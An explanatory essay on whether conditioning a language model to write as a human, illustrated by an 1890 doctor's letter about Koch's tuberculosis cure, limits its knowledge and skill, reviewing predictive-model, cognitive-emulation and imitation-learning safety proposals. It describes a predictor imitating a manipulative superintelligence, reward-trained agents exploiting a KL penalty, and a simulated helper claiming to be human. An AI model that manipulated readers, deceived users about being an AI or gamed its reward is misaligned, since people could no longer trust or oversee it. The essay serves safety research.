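# Whether conditioning a language model to simulate a human limits what it can know and do

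## Knowledge, skill and authorship in text predicted by a language model

A large language model is a program that estimates which words are likely to come next in a text. Developers train it on books, websites, articles and other documents, most of them written by people, so it can continue a document in the manner of a particular person, such as a judge, a teenager or a doctor in 1890. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep powerful AI systems from doing harm, think this ability could serve as a safeguard. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) proposes using such models to predict only what humans would write, and never what another AI would. One might hope this would keep the text within what humans can know and do, although the model's training text holds far more than any one human has read, and telling the model to write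 as a particular person does not remove the rest of what it learned.

For example, in August 1890 the bacteriologist Robert Koch told a medical congress in Berlin that he had found a substance that stopped tuberculosis in guinea pigs. Newspapers spread the news, and patients came to Berlin from all over the world, as *Vaccine Development Against Tuberculosis Over the Last 140 Years* (2021) recounts. The hope collapsed within a year. A medical editorial of July 1891, *Koch's Treatment—and Other Treatments*, declared the treatment dead and cited a German government report of 13 cures among 951 patients with the lung form of the disease.

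Suppose someone asks a present-day model for a letter dated December 1890, in which a doctor in Buffalo, New York, tells a patient with tuberculosis whether to make the journey. The model's training text almost certainly includes how events turned out, which the doctor could not have known.

### How a model comes to write as someone

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, defines a language model as a conditional probability distribution:

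p(x_i | x_1 … x_(i−1))

Here x_i is the next token (a word or a piece of one) and the terms after the bar are the tokens before x_i. To produce text, software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again. Multiplying the probabilities at each step gives the probability of a whole document. A predictive model is a model trained to give these probabilities.

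Conditioning means steering a predictive model by fixing part of what it observes. The simplest way is a prompt. If the text begins "Buffalo, 4th December 1890. My dear Mrs. Hale", the probabilities of everything after it shift. Fine-tuning, a further round of training on chosen examples, can have a similar effect. Training on a few thousand letters by Victorian physicians would make the model more likely to write like one, even without a prompt. On this view, each training example is evidence about who is writing. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a model that was trained to use archaic bird names and then stated that the United States has 38 states. The old names were evidence for a nineteenth-century speaker, and the model's other answers changed to match. Marks and his colleagues at the AI company Anthropic nonetheless think it somewhat too strong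 to say that fine-tuning is only conditioning.

The bird names worked because a model that predicts text has to infer who wrote it. Training documents seldom include a reliable account of who wrote them and what that person believed, but the next sentence depends on both. Andreas built a toy version of this problem, an encyclopedia written by three types of author. Some believe a set of propositions A, some believe a different set B, and some believe everything in both sets, even where they contradict each other. He generated 10,000 short articles, each by a single author, and trained a small neural network on them without author labels. The network still learned to tell the types of author apart. A simple classifier identified the type of author for 98% of new articles from the network's internal state at the fifth token. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A-type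 articles, it produced A-type text 89% of the time. The remaining samples were consistent only with the authors who believe both sets.

If A is the medicine of 1890 and B is what came later, those remaining samples correspond to someone who writes like a doctor of 1890 but also knows later medicine. Many people fit this description, including historians, novelists and writers of period pastiche.

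Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, put the same idea in a formula for human dialogue:

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

Here u is the next thing said, c is the context, and z is the speaker's unseen state (beliefs, goals and emotions). The formula adds up what each possible speaker would say, weighted by how well that speaker fits the context. Kang and colleagues stress that a few traits leave a person massively underspecified. For example, "A doctor, 1890" fits enthusiasts, sceptics and the novelist.

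Suppose the opening of the letter leaves a 70% chance that the writer is a real doctor of 1890 and a 30% chance that the writer is a modern novelist. Real doctors would advise against Berlin in 40% of such letters, and novelists, who know what happened, would have their doctors do so in 90%. The model should then advise against Berlin with probability 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9, or 55%. The doctors it simulates would therefore give the better advice more often than real doctors did, even though the model's predictions are correct.

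More context can lower the probability the model gives to a novelist having written the text, but only indirectly. Hubinger and colleagues compare the process that collects the training text to a camera, and point out that a user can control only what the camera shows. A prompt can put the date 1890 on a page, but it can't ensure that someone wrote the page in 1890, so the model also has to estimate the true date.

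### The model and the simulated author

The simulated author is the person whose text the user wants predicted, and the model is the system that predicts it. A simulated author placed at a past date is a period author. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) similarly distinguish a simulator from the characters it produces, and argue that the simulator's capacity is at least the sum of the capacities of all its characters. The model that predicts the Buffalo doctor's opinions about Koch was trained on documents from every side of the question and from every decade since.

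Marks and colleagues observe that when a character in a story says water boils at 50°C, the author may have intended the mistake or may not have known better. A simulated doctor who sends his patient to Berlin with high hopes is making a mistake that many real doctors made. To reproduce it accurately, the model needs a good grasp of medical opinion in 1890, which it can have while also encoding the outcome. A gap in the model's own information can produce a similar effect. Shanahan and colleagues describe a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup and which names France, the 2018 winner, as the champions. Its answer reads like that of a well-informed person speaking in 2018. Unlike the model simulating the Buffalo doctor, this model has no information about the later result.

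The model also does not settle on one doctor at the start. Shanahan and colleagues explain this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot that claims to be thinking of an object has usually not picked one, and if the player regenerates its final answer, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier replies. Similarly, the doctor may urge patience in one sample and be packing for Berlin in another. A single letter shows only one of the possible doctors, so a reader can learn little from it about the others.

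### Four things a limit could mean

People who say that a simulated human "can't know" or "can't do" something may have any of four limits in mind.

One kind is explicit leakage, in which the text states something the doctor could not have known. If he mentions the 13 cures in 951 cases, he is citing a report that did not yet exist. A reader with a good chronology can catch this error.

A simulated doctor's judgement may depend on later knowledge even when nothing in his letter reveals it. Suppose he mentions nothing later than December 1890 and tells his patient to stay at home rather than travel to Berlin for Koch's remedy. Thomas Lothrop and William Warren Potter, doctors who edited the Buffalo Medical and Surgical Journal, gave similar advice in *Koch's Discovery* (December 1890). They wrote that patients should not rush to Berlin and that doctors should not use a remedy before they knew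 what it was. They could reach this view without knowing what happened later, because Koch had kept the composition secret and nobody had yet had time to observe results. A simulated doctor might give the same advice for the same reasons. Or the model might favour caution because its training text records the remedy's failure, then add reasons from the period and produce a letter that could be identical word for word.

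Knowledge leakage occurs when output depends on information the simulated author could not have had. The knowledge bound is the claim that this does not happen and that outputs use only information the author could have had. Leakage is implicit when it shifts answers or choices without showing in the text, and it can then be detected only by measurement. For example, one could generate a thousand letters from simulated doctors about Koch's consumption cure and compare them with what the profession thought at the time. Lothrop and Potter complained that many people had accepted the cure as fully proven. *Koch and the Consumption Cure*, in the journal The Hospital (January 1891), described the "almost unquestioning faith" of Joseph Lister and other eminent men, and according to the editorial of July 1891, two thousand physicians had flocked to Berlin. Given that record, it would be suspicious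 if nearly all the simulated doctors counseled patience, and more so if they favored other new remedies of the time that went on to succeed.

Psychologists call a human version of this problem the curse of knowledge. People have difficulty setting aside what they know when thinking about someone who knows less. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) applies the term to language models. Leakage is common in experiments with these models.

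Skill is distinct from knowledge. The editorial of July 1891 quotes an older series of 640 consumptives under a physician named Flint, of whom 44 recovered over thirty-four years. A doctor in December 1890 could have reasoned from those figures that about seven patients in a hundred recover under ordinary care, so a handful of cures from Berlin would prove nothing. He could then have calculated how many patients a fair test would need. Few of his colleagues would have done this, although all the information was available. The capability bound is the claim that outputs are no better than the simulated author, or some group of humans, could produce. It means little until the group is specified, because an output could be better than this doctor could produce but worse than the best physician of 1890 could, or beyond every physician of 1890 but within the ability of a good one today. Skill and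 knowledge also overlap, because some methods were invented after the simulated author's time. A doctor of 1890 who proposes a modern randomised trial shows skill, but also knowledge he could not have had.

The last limit is that the model may not be predicting a human's output. The web now contains letters written by chatbots in the voice of Victorian physicians. If the model treats the Buffalo letter as one of these, it is predicting an AI that imitates a doctor, and any reassurance from predicting a human no longer applies, even if the letter reads exactly the same.

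Language models can infer a good deal about who wrote a text from the text alone. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether leading models could identify the author of a single document. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the writer of 55% of some 15,000 anonymous peer reviews for a 2020 machine learning conference. Success depends heavily on how familiar the model is with the writer, and another Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, named under 2% of the writers it said it did not know at all. When the researchers changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026, three of the strongest models changed at most four of their 190 verdicts on whether a human or an AI had supplied the prose or the ideas, no more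 than when the same prompt was run twice. The models were asked directly about authorship, and a model that merely continues a letter may make less use of the same clues. Even so, writing "1890" at the top of a page may not outweigh the other evidence in the text.

A text can exceed some of the four limits and stay within others. The letter that advises patience may depend on a later fact without stating it. A letter that quotes the 13 cures states a later fact but shows no unusual skill, since anyone who had seen the report could copy the number. The calculation from Flint's cases shows skill and needs no later fact. A chatbot's imitation of a dull, ill-informed country doctor could stay within every limit on content and ability even though its author isn't human.

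One remedy for hindsight is a prompted cutoff, an instruction to answer as if nothing after a given date were known. This may remove mentions of later events while leaving judgements that are still influenced by them. Another is a period-only model, which lacks the later information because it is trained only on text written before the date, though how skilled it might be is a separate question.

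### Today's assistants

The model discussed so far has been trained only to predict text. Most people use systems that have also gone through post-training, in which developers train a text predictor further, by examples or by reinforcement learning (rewarding good responses), until it behaves as an assistant or agent. Kang and colleagues argue that post-training replaces the broad mixture of possible speakers with one consistent voice, and so makes the model less able to imitate whichever person the context suggests.

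*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after post-training by how much probability each gave to the actual responses of 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. The post-trained versions did worse in almost every comparison. The average differences were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason step by step. But across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, the gap for instruction-trained versions grew from 0.02 to 0.16. Giving the models details about each participant, including age, nationality and education where available, made almost no difference to predictions of what that individual would do, before or after post-training. A short description of a Buffalo doctor might likewise change the letter's voice without much changing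 its judgements.

Post-training can also affect text that a model writes as someone else. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to choose between a harmless probability puzzle and a request for help with mass poisoning. The model wrote the result that led to the puzzle 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across many such cases, the version without post-training typically stayed near even odds. Outside conversations, Marks and colleagues find that post-trained models mostly continue text much as pure predictors do. An assistant asked to play a doctor from 1890 therefore acts partly as a pure predictor and partly as its post-training shaped it, and results about models with post-training may not carry over to models without it, or vice versa.

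The questions are whether conditioning a model to write as a human limits what it can know, what it can do, both or neither, and which of the safety proposals depend on a limit that does not hold.

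## Safety proposals that restrict a model to predicting humans

The most detailed of these proposals, from Hubinger and colleagues, aims chiefly to avoid predicting the output of malign AIs. They want to use powerful predictive models for useful work, such as AI safety research. But a model that predicts documents writes what a likely author would have written, and that author could be an AI with harmful aims. The text would then be a prediction of what such an AI would publish, including anything meant to manipulate readers. They propose asking only for work that the model will attribute to humans.

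Restricting a model to predicting humans limits users to what humans could do. Hubinger and colleagues call this the main way their method could lose out to less careful ones. The basic proposal doesn't need the simulated author to be ignorant, however. A simulated researcher who had read far more than any real one would presumably suit them well, provided the model was still predicting a human.

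### Conditioning on a better author

A user can condition a model on an observation, but not directly on the facts behind it. Hubinger and colleagues call this kind of conditioning an observation conditional. For example, a user could condition on an 1891 newspaper report that Koch's remedy had cured hundreds of tuberculosis patients, but not on the cures themselves. The model then has to assign probabilities to the possible explanations for the report, such as that the remedy worked, the reporter was credulous, or the page comes from a novel.

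A model can infer earlier events from later ones. If someone finds buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, for example, it was very likely there yesterday. Hubinger and colleagues hope to use such inferences to get the results of long research without doing the research. A user can show the model a researcher starting a project and the title page of a report from a year later, and the model can then infer what happened in between.

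In a small test of this approach, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 received the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" and replied that no single solution existed. (The alignment problem is how to make AI systems pursue what people intend.) When the prompt presented the same title as a technical report from ARC, an AI safety research group, the model wrote an introduction that promised a full solution. The test didn't show whether this was the model's best attempt at a solution or only an imitation of a document that claims to have one.

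Another difficulty is that the model may treat the prompt as fiction. A post titled "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" could be serious or an April Fools' joke. Hubinger and colleagues suggest adding evidence, such as detailed reviews, signed testimonials and sightings of the post on several different days. Developers could also attach the true date and web address to every training document, so that users could condition on those too. A capable model may still recognise that it has received a prompt and extend the prompt. Hubinger and colleagues expect developers to solve that problem for commercial reasons, since a model that does this is of little use.

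Dates were already a problem in 2023, when an older version of GPT-3.5 often judged newspaper excerpts inauthentic if they were dated after 2022, although it had accepted the same excerpts with earlier dates. It also accepted a report of snow in New York in July, and could reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same article dated 2100. Hubinger and colleagues tentatively concluded that the model treated text from the future as fiction.

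### When the likeliest author is an AI

In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess most likely came from exceptional human players, but by 2022 a strong enough game almost certainly came from a computer. Hubinger and colleagues expect the same change in other kinds of work as AI systems improve and produce more of the text online. A model asked for outstanding work would then be increasingly likely to predict an AI author.

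They saw an early sign of this when GPT-3.5 wrote a bland article on the future of AI. Asked at the end who had written it, the model answered "an AI writer", but when the question came at the top of the page, it named someone called Sophia. The model had already gone through post-training, which may have inclined it to describe itself as an AI, so the example is suggestive at best.

Hubinger and colleagues worry most about a model imitating a malign superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human and hostile to human interests. This could happen even if the training text contains nothing by such an AI. The model only has to give some probability to one existing, and that probability rises when a user asks for something humans are unlikely to produce. Hubinger and colleagues argue that even a model of human-level ability would be dangerous when imitating one, just as it would be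 unwise to trust a human researcher who was doing their best to act as a malign superintelligence would. They also assume that reading any such output is fatal. This is a cautious working assumption, but it is surely too strong for weak models, which would imitate a superintelligence poorly.

The risk can be calculated. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, a post written under Hubinger's mentorship, uses Bayes' rule in its odds form:

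posterior odds = prior odds × P(observation | superintelligence) / P(observation | no superintelligence)

Suppose the model assigns a 1% probability to a malign superintelligence already existing, which is odds of 1 to 99. Suppose also that the superintelligence can stage any observation and knows which ones people will ask for, so the observation has a probability of 1 if the superintelligence exists. If the observation would otherwise have a probability of 0.1%, it is 1,000 times as likely with the superintelligence as without it. Conditioning on the observation then raises the odds to 1,000 to 99, and the probability that a superintelligence produced the text rises from 1% to about 91%.

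The table gives the result for other requests, and for a model that starts with a much lower estimate.

| Probability of the observation without a superintelligence | Posterior from a 1% prior | Posterior from a 0.01% prior |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 50% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 9% |

Hubinger and colleagues describe the prior probability of a superintelligence as a floor. Once a request is less probable than that, the text is more likely than not to come from the predicted superintelligence. A user might try to get around this by conditioning on events that would slow AI development, such as a disaster at chip factories or a nuclear war that some safety researchers survive. That lowers the chance that someone builds a superintelligence later, but it can't rule out one that already exists and could have faked the news reports of those events. The probabilities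 also come from the model, so a war that seems plausible to the user may be assigned a low probability by a model with more information about international politics.

The result depends heavily on the superintelligence's power to stage observations. If it would produce the requested text only 10% of the time, the fraction in the example drops to 100 and the posterior to about 50%. The superintelligence's reason for staging anything is also speculative. It would have to expect people in other possible worlds to ask a model for research, and plant text in its own world to influence them.

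The calculation also assumes that the model weighs explanations correctly. When a reader questioned this picture online, a member of Hubinger and Jermyn's team replied that it was only a way of thinking about the model, and that they did not expect a real model to contain anything like a network of hidden causes that it reasons back through. The 91% is therefore what an ideal predictor would give, and a real model could give more or less.

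If the danger is so great, why ask the model at all? *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* compares asking with carrying out the plan in the real world. Let c be the chance that a plan succeeds without interference, and n the probability the model gives to a world with no manipulative AI. If a user conditions on the plan's success, the chance that the result is genuine is

nc / (nc + 1 − n)

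When n is 99% and c is 20%, this probability is about 95%, while the plan has a 20% chance of working in reality. When n is 50%, the probability falls to about 17%, so acting is the better choice. The simulated researchers also have an easier task, because they only have to write down a solution, not get anyone to adopt it.

The same arithmetic makes long chains of requests riskier. Suppose each of three results has a one-in-ten chance of appearing, and the user feeds each into the next prompt. Together they have a probability of 0.1%, so the chance that they come from the superintelligence is again 91%. If the user asks for the three separately, each has about a 9% chance of coming from the superintelligence, and the chance that at least one does is about 25% if the risks are independent. Hubinger and colleagues therefore prefer to divide research into parts that the model can do in parallel,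 although much research can't be divided that way.

### Asking for less

A simpler response is to make requests that humans could plausibly fulfil. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that, without special care, conditioning may become unsafe as soon as a user asks for more than a median human would do. Careful conditioning might extend the safe range to the "max human" level, which covers any task that some group of highly capable people could accomplish under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, such as five years. Above that level, the request itself makes it almost certain that the model will predict an AI.

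Asking a model for more than it can do is also a mistake, because it makes the model more likely to predict an AI author without improving the work. Hubinger and colleagues recommend staying on the capability elicitation frontier, where a request calls for exactly as much ability as the model has. To find it, a user could write a series of increasingly improbable prompts, measure the quality of the answers, and stop when quality stops improving. By this standard, nobody should ask for a full solution to alignment until a model can produce one.

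Which methods are safe depends on how capable the model is. Weak models have no dangerous abilities, so any method is safe. Stronger ones need careful conditioning, and Hubinger and colleagues know of no safe method for models above the highest human level. They hope that before models reach that level, they will be useful enough to help researchers align the next ones. For that to work, some task that improves humanity's prospects must be too hard for a median human but possible for the best group of humans.

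Restricting the model to predicting humans has other drawbacks. Models often do better when they write out their reasoning in steps, but under this restriction they have to predict the steps a human would write, and people may divide a problem in ways that don't suit a model's strengths. A model that predicts a helpful human will also claim to be human when a user asks. Hubinger and colleagues suggest predicting a human who is pretending to be an AI, or having another model rewrite the answers, but they concede that either arrangement might be odd enough to make the model predict an AI author instead of a human one.

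Another option is to remove AI-written text from the training data, in the hope that the model learns never to predict it. Hubinger and colleagues object that if any such text remains, a model that never predicts it no longer fits the data. Even a perfect filter would not be enough, because a superintelligence could persuade humans to write what it wanted.

### Two ways of predicting the past

If the floor depends on the probability the model assigns to a superintelligence existing, a user could ask about a time when one was less likely to exist. The two columns of the table differ in this way. Hubinger and colleagues offer two versions of this idea.

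In one proposal, developers train the model only on old text and ask it what happened between the last document and the day they built the model. For example, they could stop the training text at 2015 and ask for research from the following ten years. The model has no record of those years, so knowledge of what happened can't bias its predictions. Hubinger and colleagues see two main drawbacks. Developers lose all the more recent training text, and users can ask about only a short stretch of time.

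Even this model has one clue about events after 2015, because its own existence, size and design are evidence of how technology developed. Hubinger and colleagues worry that it might treat its own creation as a fixed fact and predict only histories that lead to it. It would then be predicting a world with a powerful AI in it, which is what the user wanted to avoid.

In the other version, developers train the model on all the available text, and the user conditions it on a different past. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of training a model on text up to 2022, then conditioning it on a nuclear war having happened in 2020. If the model could predict what followed, it could simulate long periods without AI while still drawing on all its training text. They call this approach very promising if the model generalises well.

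But they aren't confident that it will. The model's training data contains no record of such a war. The model might treat the alternative history as real, but it might also treat it as fiction, or as evidence that a superintelligence had tampered with the past. They also fear that the real record would pull the model's predictions back towards what happened, so that a user could change only minor details. They consider the approach fairly dangerous unless researchers understand how a model interprets such a prompt. Asking today's models to write as a doctor of 1890 relies on a similar ability, since the model has to leave out what it learned about later years.

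Predicting the past can also avoid self-fulfilling predictions. If a model forecasts that a share price will fall, its readers may sell and cause the fall. A model that favours such forecasts would influence events, possibly by steering the world towards states that are easy to predict. It can't do this when predicting a past year, provided it correctly identifies the year as past. Hubinger and colleagues still think the predicted world should contain no powerful AIs, because a model might predict other systems that were in turn predicting it.

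Hubinger and colleagues had called it highly unsafe to ask a predictor to predict an AI, but the leading developers post-train their models and present them to users as AI assistants. The proposal allows post-training that only conditions a predictor. If post-training produces something other than a predictor, the proposal's safeguards don't apply, by its own terms. As of 2026, it is unresolved whether post-training does more than condition the model, and Marks and colleagues doubt that fine-tuning is only conditioning.

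### Cognitive emulation

Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, also wanted AI that stays within human limits, but did not trust a large predictor to provide it. The company's *Cognitive Emulation*, published in February 2023, proposes systems that would follow the steps of human reasoning, whatever software carried them out. Such a system would play chess well only because it played the way a skilled person does. Its builders would understand its parts, so they would know what it could do and could make sure it stayed within human limits.

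Conjecture used the word "Magic" for computation that works without anyone knowing how, and large language models contain a lot of it. The company accepted that useful systems would need some Magic, but wanted builders to use as little as possible and keep track of where it was. It contrasted cognitive emulation with the older idea of copying a person's brain into a computer. People might trust such a copy because they trust the original, but its workings would be as obscure as any language model's, whereas a cognitive emulation is supposed to be understandable in itself. As a test, replacing the people in any organisation with emulations should not drastically change how the organisation behaves.

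Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) turned this idea into design rules. Under these rules, builders should write out human reasoning explicitly, use the most specialised model that can do each part, keep a person in charge, and avoid autonomous agents and large models that nobody can interpret. If this worked, the main remaining danger would be people misusing the systems.

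The plan has an advantage over conditioning because its limit on ability would come from how the system is built, not from whom a model is predicting. But Conjecture withheld most technical details, which gave outsiders little reason to believe that anyone could build a competent system this way. A reader of the original post also disputed Conjecture's claim that humanity has long experience of building safe institutions out of humans, citing the companies racing to develop AI as counterevidence.

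*A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) kept the idea in Conjecture's plans as the last of five phases, after work on programming languages and infrastructure. In March 2026 Connor Leahy, the chief executive, announced that Conjecture was winding down. He moved to ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to prevent human extinction from superintelligence.

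### Imitating a person who can be asked

The computer scientist Michael Cohen has made a more mathematical case for limiting a system to what a human would do. He favours imitation learning, in which a system learns to act as a person would by observing that person. A system trained to maximise a reward might do best by seizing control of whatever delivers the reward, whereas an imitator would do so only if the person would.

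In 2021 Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda described an imitator and proved something close to this about it. The imitator keeps many candidate models of the person and reweights them as it watches. Before each action, it takes the candidates that still have substantial weight and gives every possible action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person to choose.

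Suppose two candidates are left. One gives 70% to action A and 30% to action B, and the other gives 60% and 40%. The imitator takes A with probability 60%, takes B with probability 30%, and asks for help 10% of the time. As long as the correct model is among the candidates, the imitator is never more likely to take an action on its own than the person would be. Another candidate might match the person's behaviour perfectly until it gives a high probability to a terrible action. The imitator would still be very unlikely to take that action on its own, because the correct model gives it almost no probability.

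Cohen, Hutter and Nanda used this to derive an upper limit on the probability of any event that would have been unlikely with the person in charge. They also showed that requests for help soon become rare. The theorem covers welcome events as well as dangerous ones, so it also limits how often the imitator could achieve something the person almost never would. Of the results in these proposals, it comes closest to a proven limit on capability. A language model trained on the web doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, since it learns from millions of authors and can't ask the one it is imitating for help.

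Developers often take a model that predicts human text and train it further for reward, with a penalty for straying too far from the original predictions. Hubinger and colleagues count this as one way of conditioning. In 2024 Cohen and Hutter, with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, showed that the penalty becomes unreliable when the system is very good at getting reward. In unfamiliar situations a predictor is uncertain what a human would do, so it assigns some probability to actions no human would take, and the system can move towards those actions with little penalty. They thought current systems were too weak to fail in exactly this way, but found some evidence of the problem when they trained a language model.

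### What each proposal needs to be true

- Predicting humans in the present or near future needs a model that really is a predictor, requests that stay above the floor, and worthwhile tasks below the max human level. It does not need the simulated author to be ignorant of anything in particular.
- Training only on old text and predicting forward needs enough old text to make a capable model, and no later text mixed in. The model must also infer little from its own existence.
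- Training on everything and conditioning on a different past needs a model that follows the alternative history without treating it as fiction or manipulation, and without letting the real record pull it back. Of all these proposals, this one comes closest to needing the knowledge bound.
- Asking for less needs a reliable measure of how good the answers are, so that the user can tell when a more ambitious prompt has stopped helping.
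- Cognitive emulation needs people to be able to build competent systems from parts they understand, and to predict from those parts what the whole can do.
- Imitation learning with Cohen's guarantee needs a correct model of the person among the candidates, a person who is available to answer, and a person whose own conduct is safe.

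## What probability theory says about the limit

A simple argument suggests that a model writing as a person should stay within that person's limits. If the model writes each possible letter about as often as a real doctor of 1890 would, it will seldom write anything he would seldom write, including facts he couldn't know and solutions to problems he couldn't solve. The argument is valid, but it applies only if the model closely matches the right author over the whole text.

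### The argument for a limit

Let P(x) be the probability that the real author writes the text x in some situation, and Q(x) the probability that the model does. The total variation distance between the two is half the sum of their differences over all possible texts:

d = ½ Σ |Q(x) − P(x)|

The distance is 0 if the two match exactly and 1 if no text could come from both.

Now take any event A that depends only on the text, such as the letter solving a certain problem. Its probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts in which it happens, so

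Q(A) − P(A) = Σ (Q(x) − P(x)), summing over the texts x in A

This difference is largest when A contains exactly those texts that the model writes more often than the author. Since P and Q each add up to 1, the model's total excess on those texts equals its total shortfall on all the others. Each is therefore half the sum of the absolute differences, which is d. It follows that

Q(A) ≤ P(A) + d

Suppose 2% of a Buffalo doctor's letters would contain a calculation of how many patients a fair test of Koch's remedy needs, and the distance d is 5%. Then at most 7% of the model's letters can contain the calculation. The doctor could never cite the German report of 1891, so at most 5% of the model's letters can cite it. The same limit applies to implicit leakage, because the share of letters that advise a patient to stay at home can differ between the model and the doctor by at most five percentage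 points. A small enough distance would come close to giving both the capability bound and the knowledge bound.

However, the limit is weak for rare events. Something the doctor would write once in a million letters could appear in 5% of the model's letters, 50,000 times as often. The limit also applies to each letter separately, so the risk can grow with the number of letters. If d is 1% and a user generates 100 letters, the chance that at least one contains something the doctor would never write can be as high as 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. A user who keeps only the most impressive letter may well pick one that does.

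Training a model for reward can be worse than picking the best of many samples. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues considered a system that maximises reward while staying within a fixed total variation distance of a trusted person's behaviour. They proved that the only actions it takes with higher probability than the person would are those with the highest expected reward. If those actions are harmful, the system makes them as likely as the limit allows, even when it has a perfect model of the person.

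### Long texts

A language model writes one token at a time, so a small error at each token can become a large one over a whole letter. Suppose that after any opening, the model's probabilities for the next token are within a total variation distance of 0.001 of the author's. One can then pair the model's random choices with the author's so that they agree at least 99.9% of the time at each step. Over 1,000 tokens, they agree throughout with a probability of at least 0.999^1000, or 37%. The distance between the whole texts is therefore at most 63%. For an error of ε per token and a length of n tokens, the general formula is

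d ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^n

The distance can reach this limit. For example, if the model has a one-in-a-thousand chance at each token of writing something the author never would, 63% of its 1,000-token texts contain at least one such thing.

| Length of text | Error of 0.001 per token | Error of 0.0001 per token | Error of 0.00001 per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 9.5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 tokens | 63% | 9.5% | 1% |
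| 10,000 tokens | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |

These are worst cases. A model could be far from the doctor by this measure just because it uses more commas, without knowing anything he didn't. So a large distance removes the guarantee, but it isn't evidence that the model is using knowledge the doctor lacked.

The table also assumes that the error per token stays the same, but it may grow. Each token the model writes becomes part of the text it has to continue, so a mistake can lead it into situations unlike anything in its training text. For example, a model commenting on a chess game might write that a player has lost the queen when it is still on the board, then continue as if the queen were gone. Critics of language models, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, have emphasized this problem.

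*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a standard result about how an imitator's mistakes accumulate. If an imitator makes a mistake with probability ε per action in the situations its teacher meets, it may make up to T²ε mistakes over T actions when it acts on its own. This is because it has T chances to make a first mistake, and each can lead to mistakes in up to T later actions. With an error rate of 0.001 and 1,000 actions, the limit is 1,000 mistakes, so every action could be wrong.

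The outlook is better for language models, which are trained to minimise the logarithmic loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Added up over a document, this loss measures how well the model predicted the whole document. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that an imitator trained this way need not do worse on longer tasks, provided the total reward at stake stays fixed and the range of models it learns from isn't too complex. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer runs did not make the imitator worse. Experiments with generated text gave similar but less clear-cut results.

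Their main proof assumes that training can produce a model that matches the author exactly. No real language model is likely to match every human author. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that without an exact match, the quality of text from a model trained on the logarithmic loss can decline as the text gets longer. How fast the error grows also depends on how one measures the distance between texts, according to *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (2026).

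### What a low training loss leaves open

Using the table requires knowing the model's error per token when it writes as a doctor of 1890. The training loss is an average over all documents, so errors on rare ones barely affect it. Suppose letters by such doctors make up one in a million training documents. A model could be completely wrong about them, with a distance of 1, and add only a millionth to its average distance. The average would have to be below five in a hundred million to guarantee, by itself, a distance below 5% on the letters. It gives no guarantee for a prompt unlike anything in the training text.

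The loss also penalises some errors much more than others. The part of it that better prediction could remove is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, from the author to the model:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

The loss weights each text by how often the author writes it. It therefore rises sharply when a model rules out something the author does write, but only slightly when the model sometimes writes what he never would. Suppose 10% of the model's letters mention a later event and the rest follow the doctor's distribution. The extra loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.1 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), for an entire letter. In a letter of 1,000 tokens, that is 0.0001 nats per token. Swapping P and Q in the formula makes the divergence infinite, because the model sometimes writes letters the doctor never would.

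A standard result called Pinsker's inequality turns a KL divergence into a limit on total variation distance:

d ≤ √(KL/2)

To guarantee a distance of at most 5% this way, the divergence over the whole letter must be no more than 0.005 nats, or five millionths of a nat per token. A developer would have to show this for letters by doctors of 1890 in particular, not just on average over the web.

In unfamiliar situations, a predictor also gives some probability to things no person would do. Cohen and colleagues (2024) tested how far a system trained for reward can exploit this. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a chat and rewarded it for cheerful replies from the student. The agent's behaviour could differ only by a limited amount from that of Mixtral, a model that had learned only to predict text. With a limit of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing,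 because the student then said nothing either, which earned a middling reward. With a limit of 10 nats, it moved much of the way towards silence. A limit of 10 nats is roughly enough to reach behaviour that the predictor would produce once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubted that real teachers ignore their students that often, so the predictor had probably overestimated how likely people were to do it.

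The cautious imitator that Cohen and colleagues (2021) designed avoids this problem by asking for help whenever its candidate models of the person make different predictions. It limits the KL divergence in the other direction, from the imitator to the person. In a simulation, it took over from a travel agent whose three fussy clients would leave if their restaurant recommendations stopped matching their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked the agent for help about 490 times per run, and no client left. The guarantee is still loose, because as an event becomes less likely under the person, the limit on how often the imitator can cause it falls much more slowly than the event's probability.

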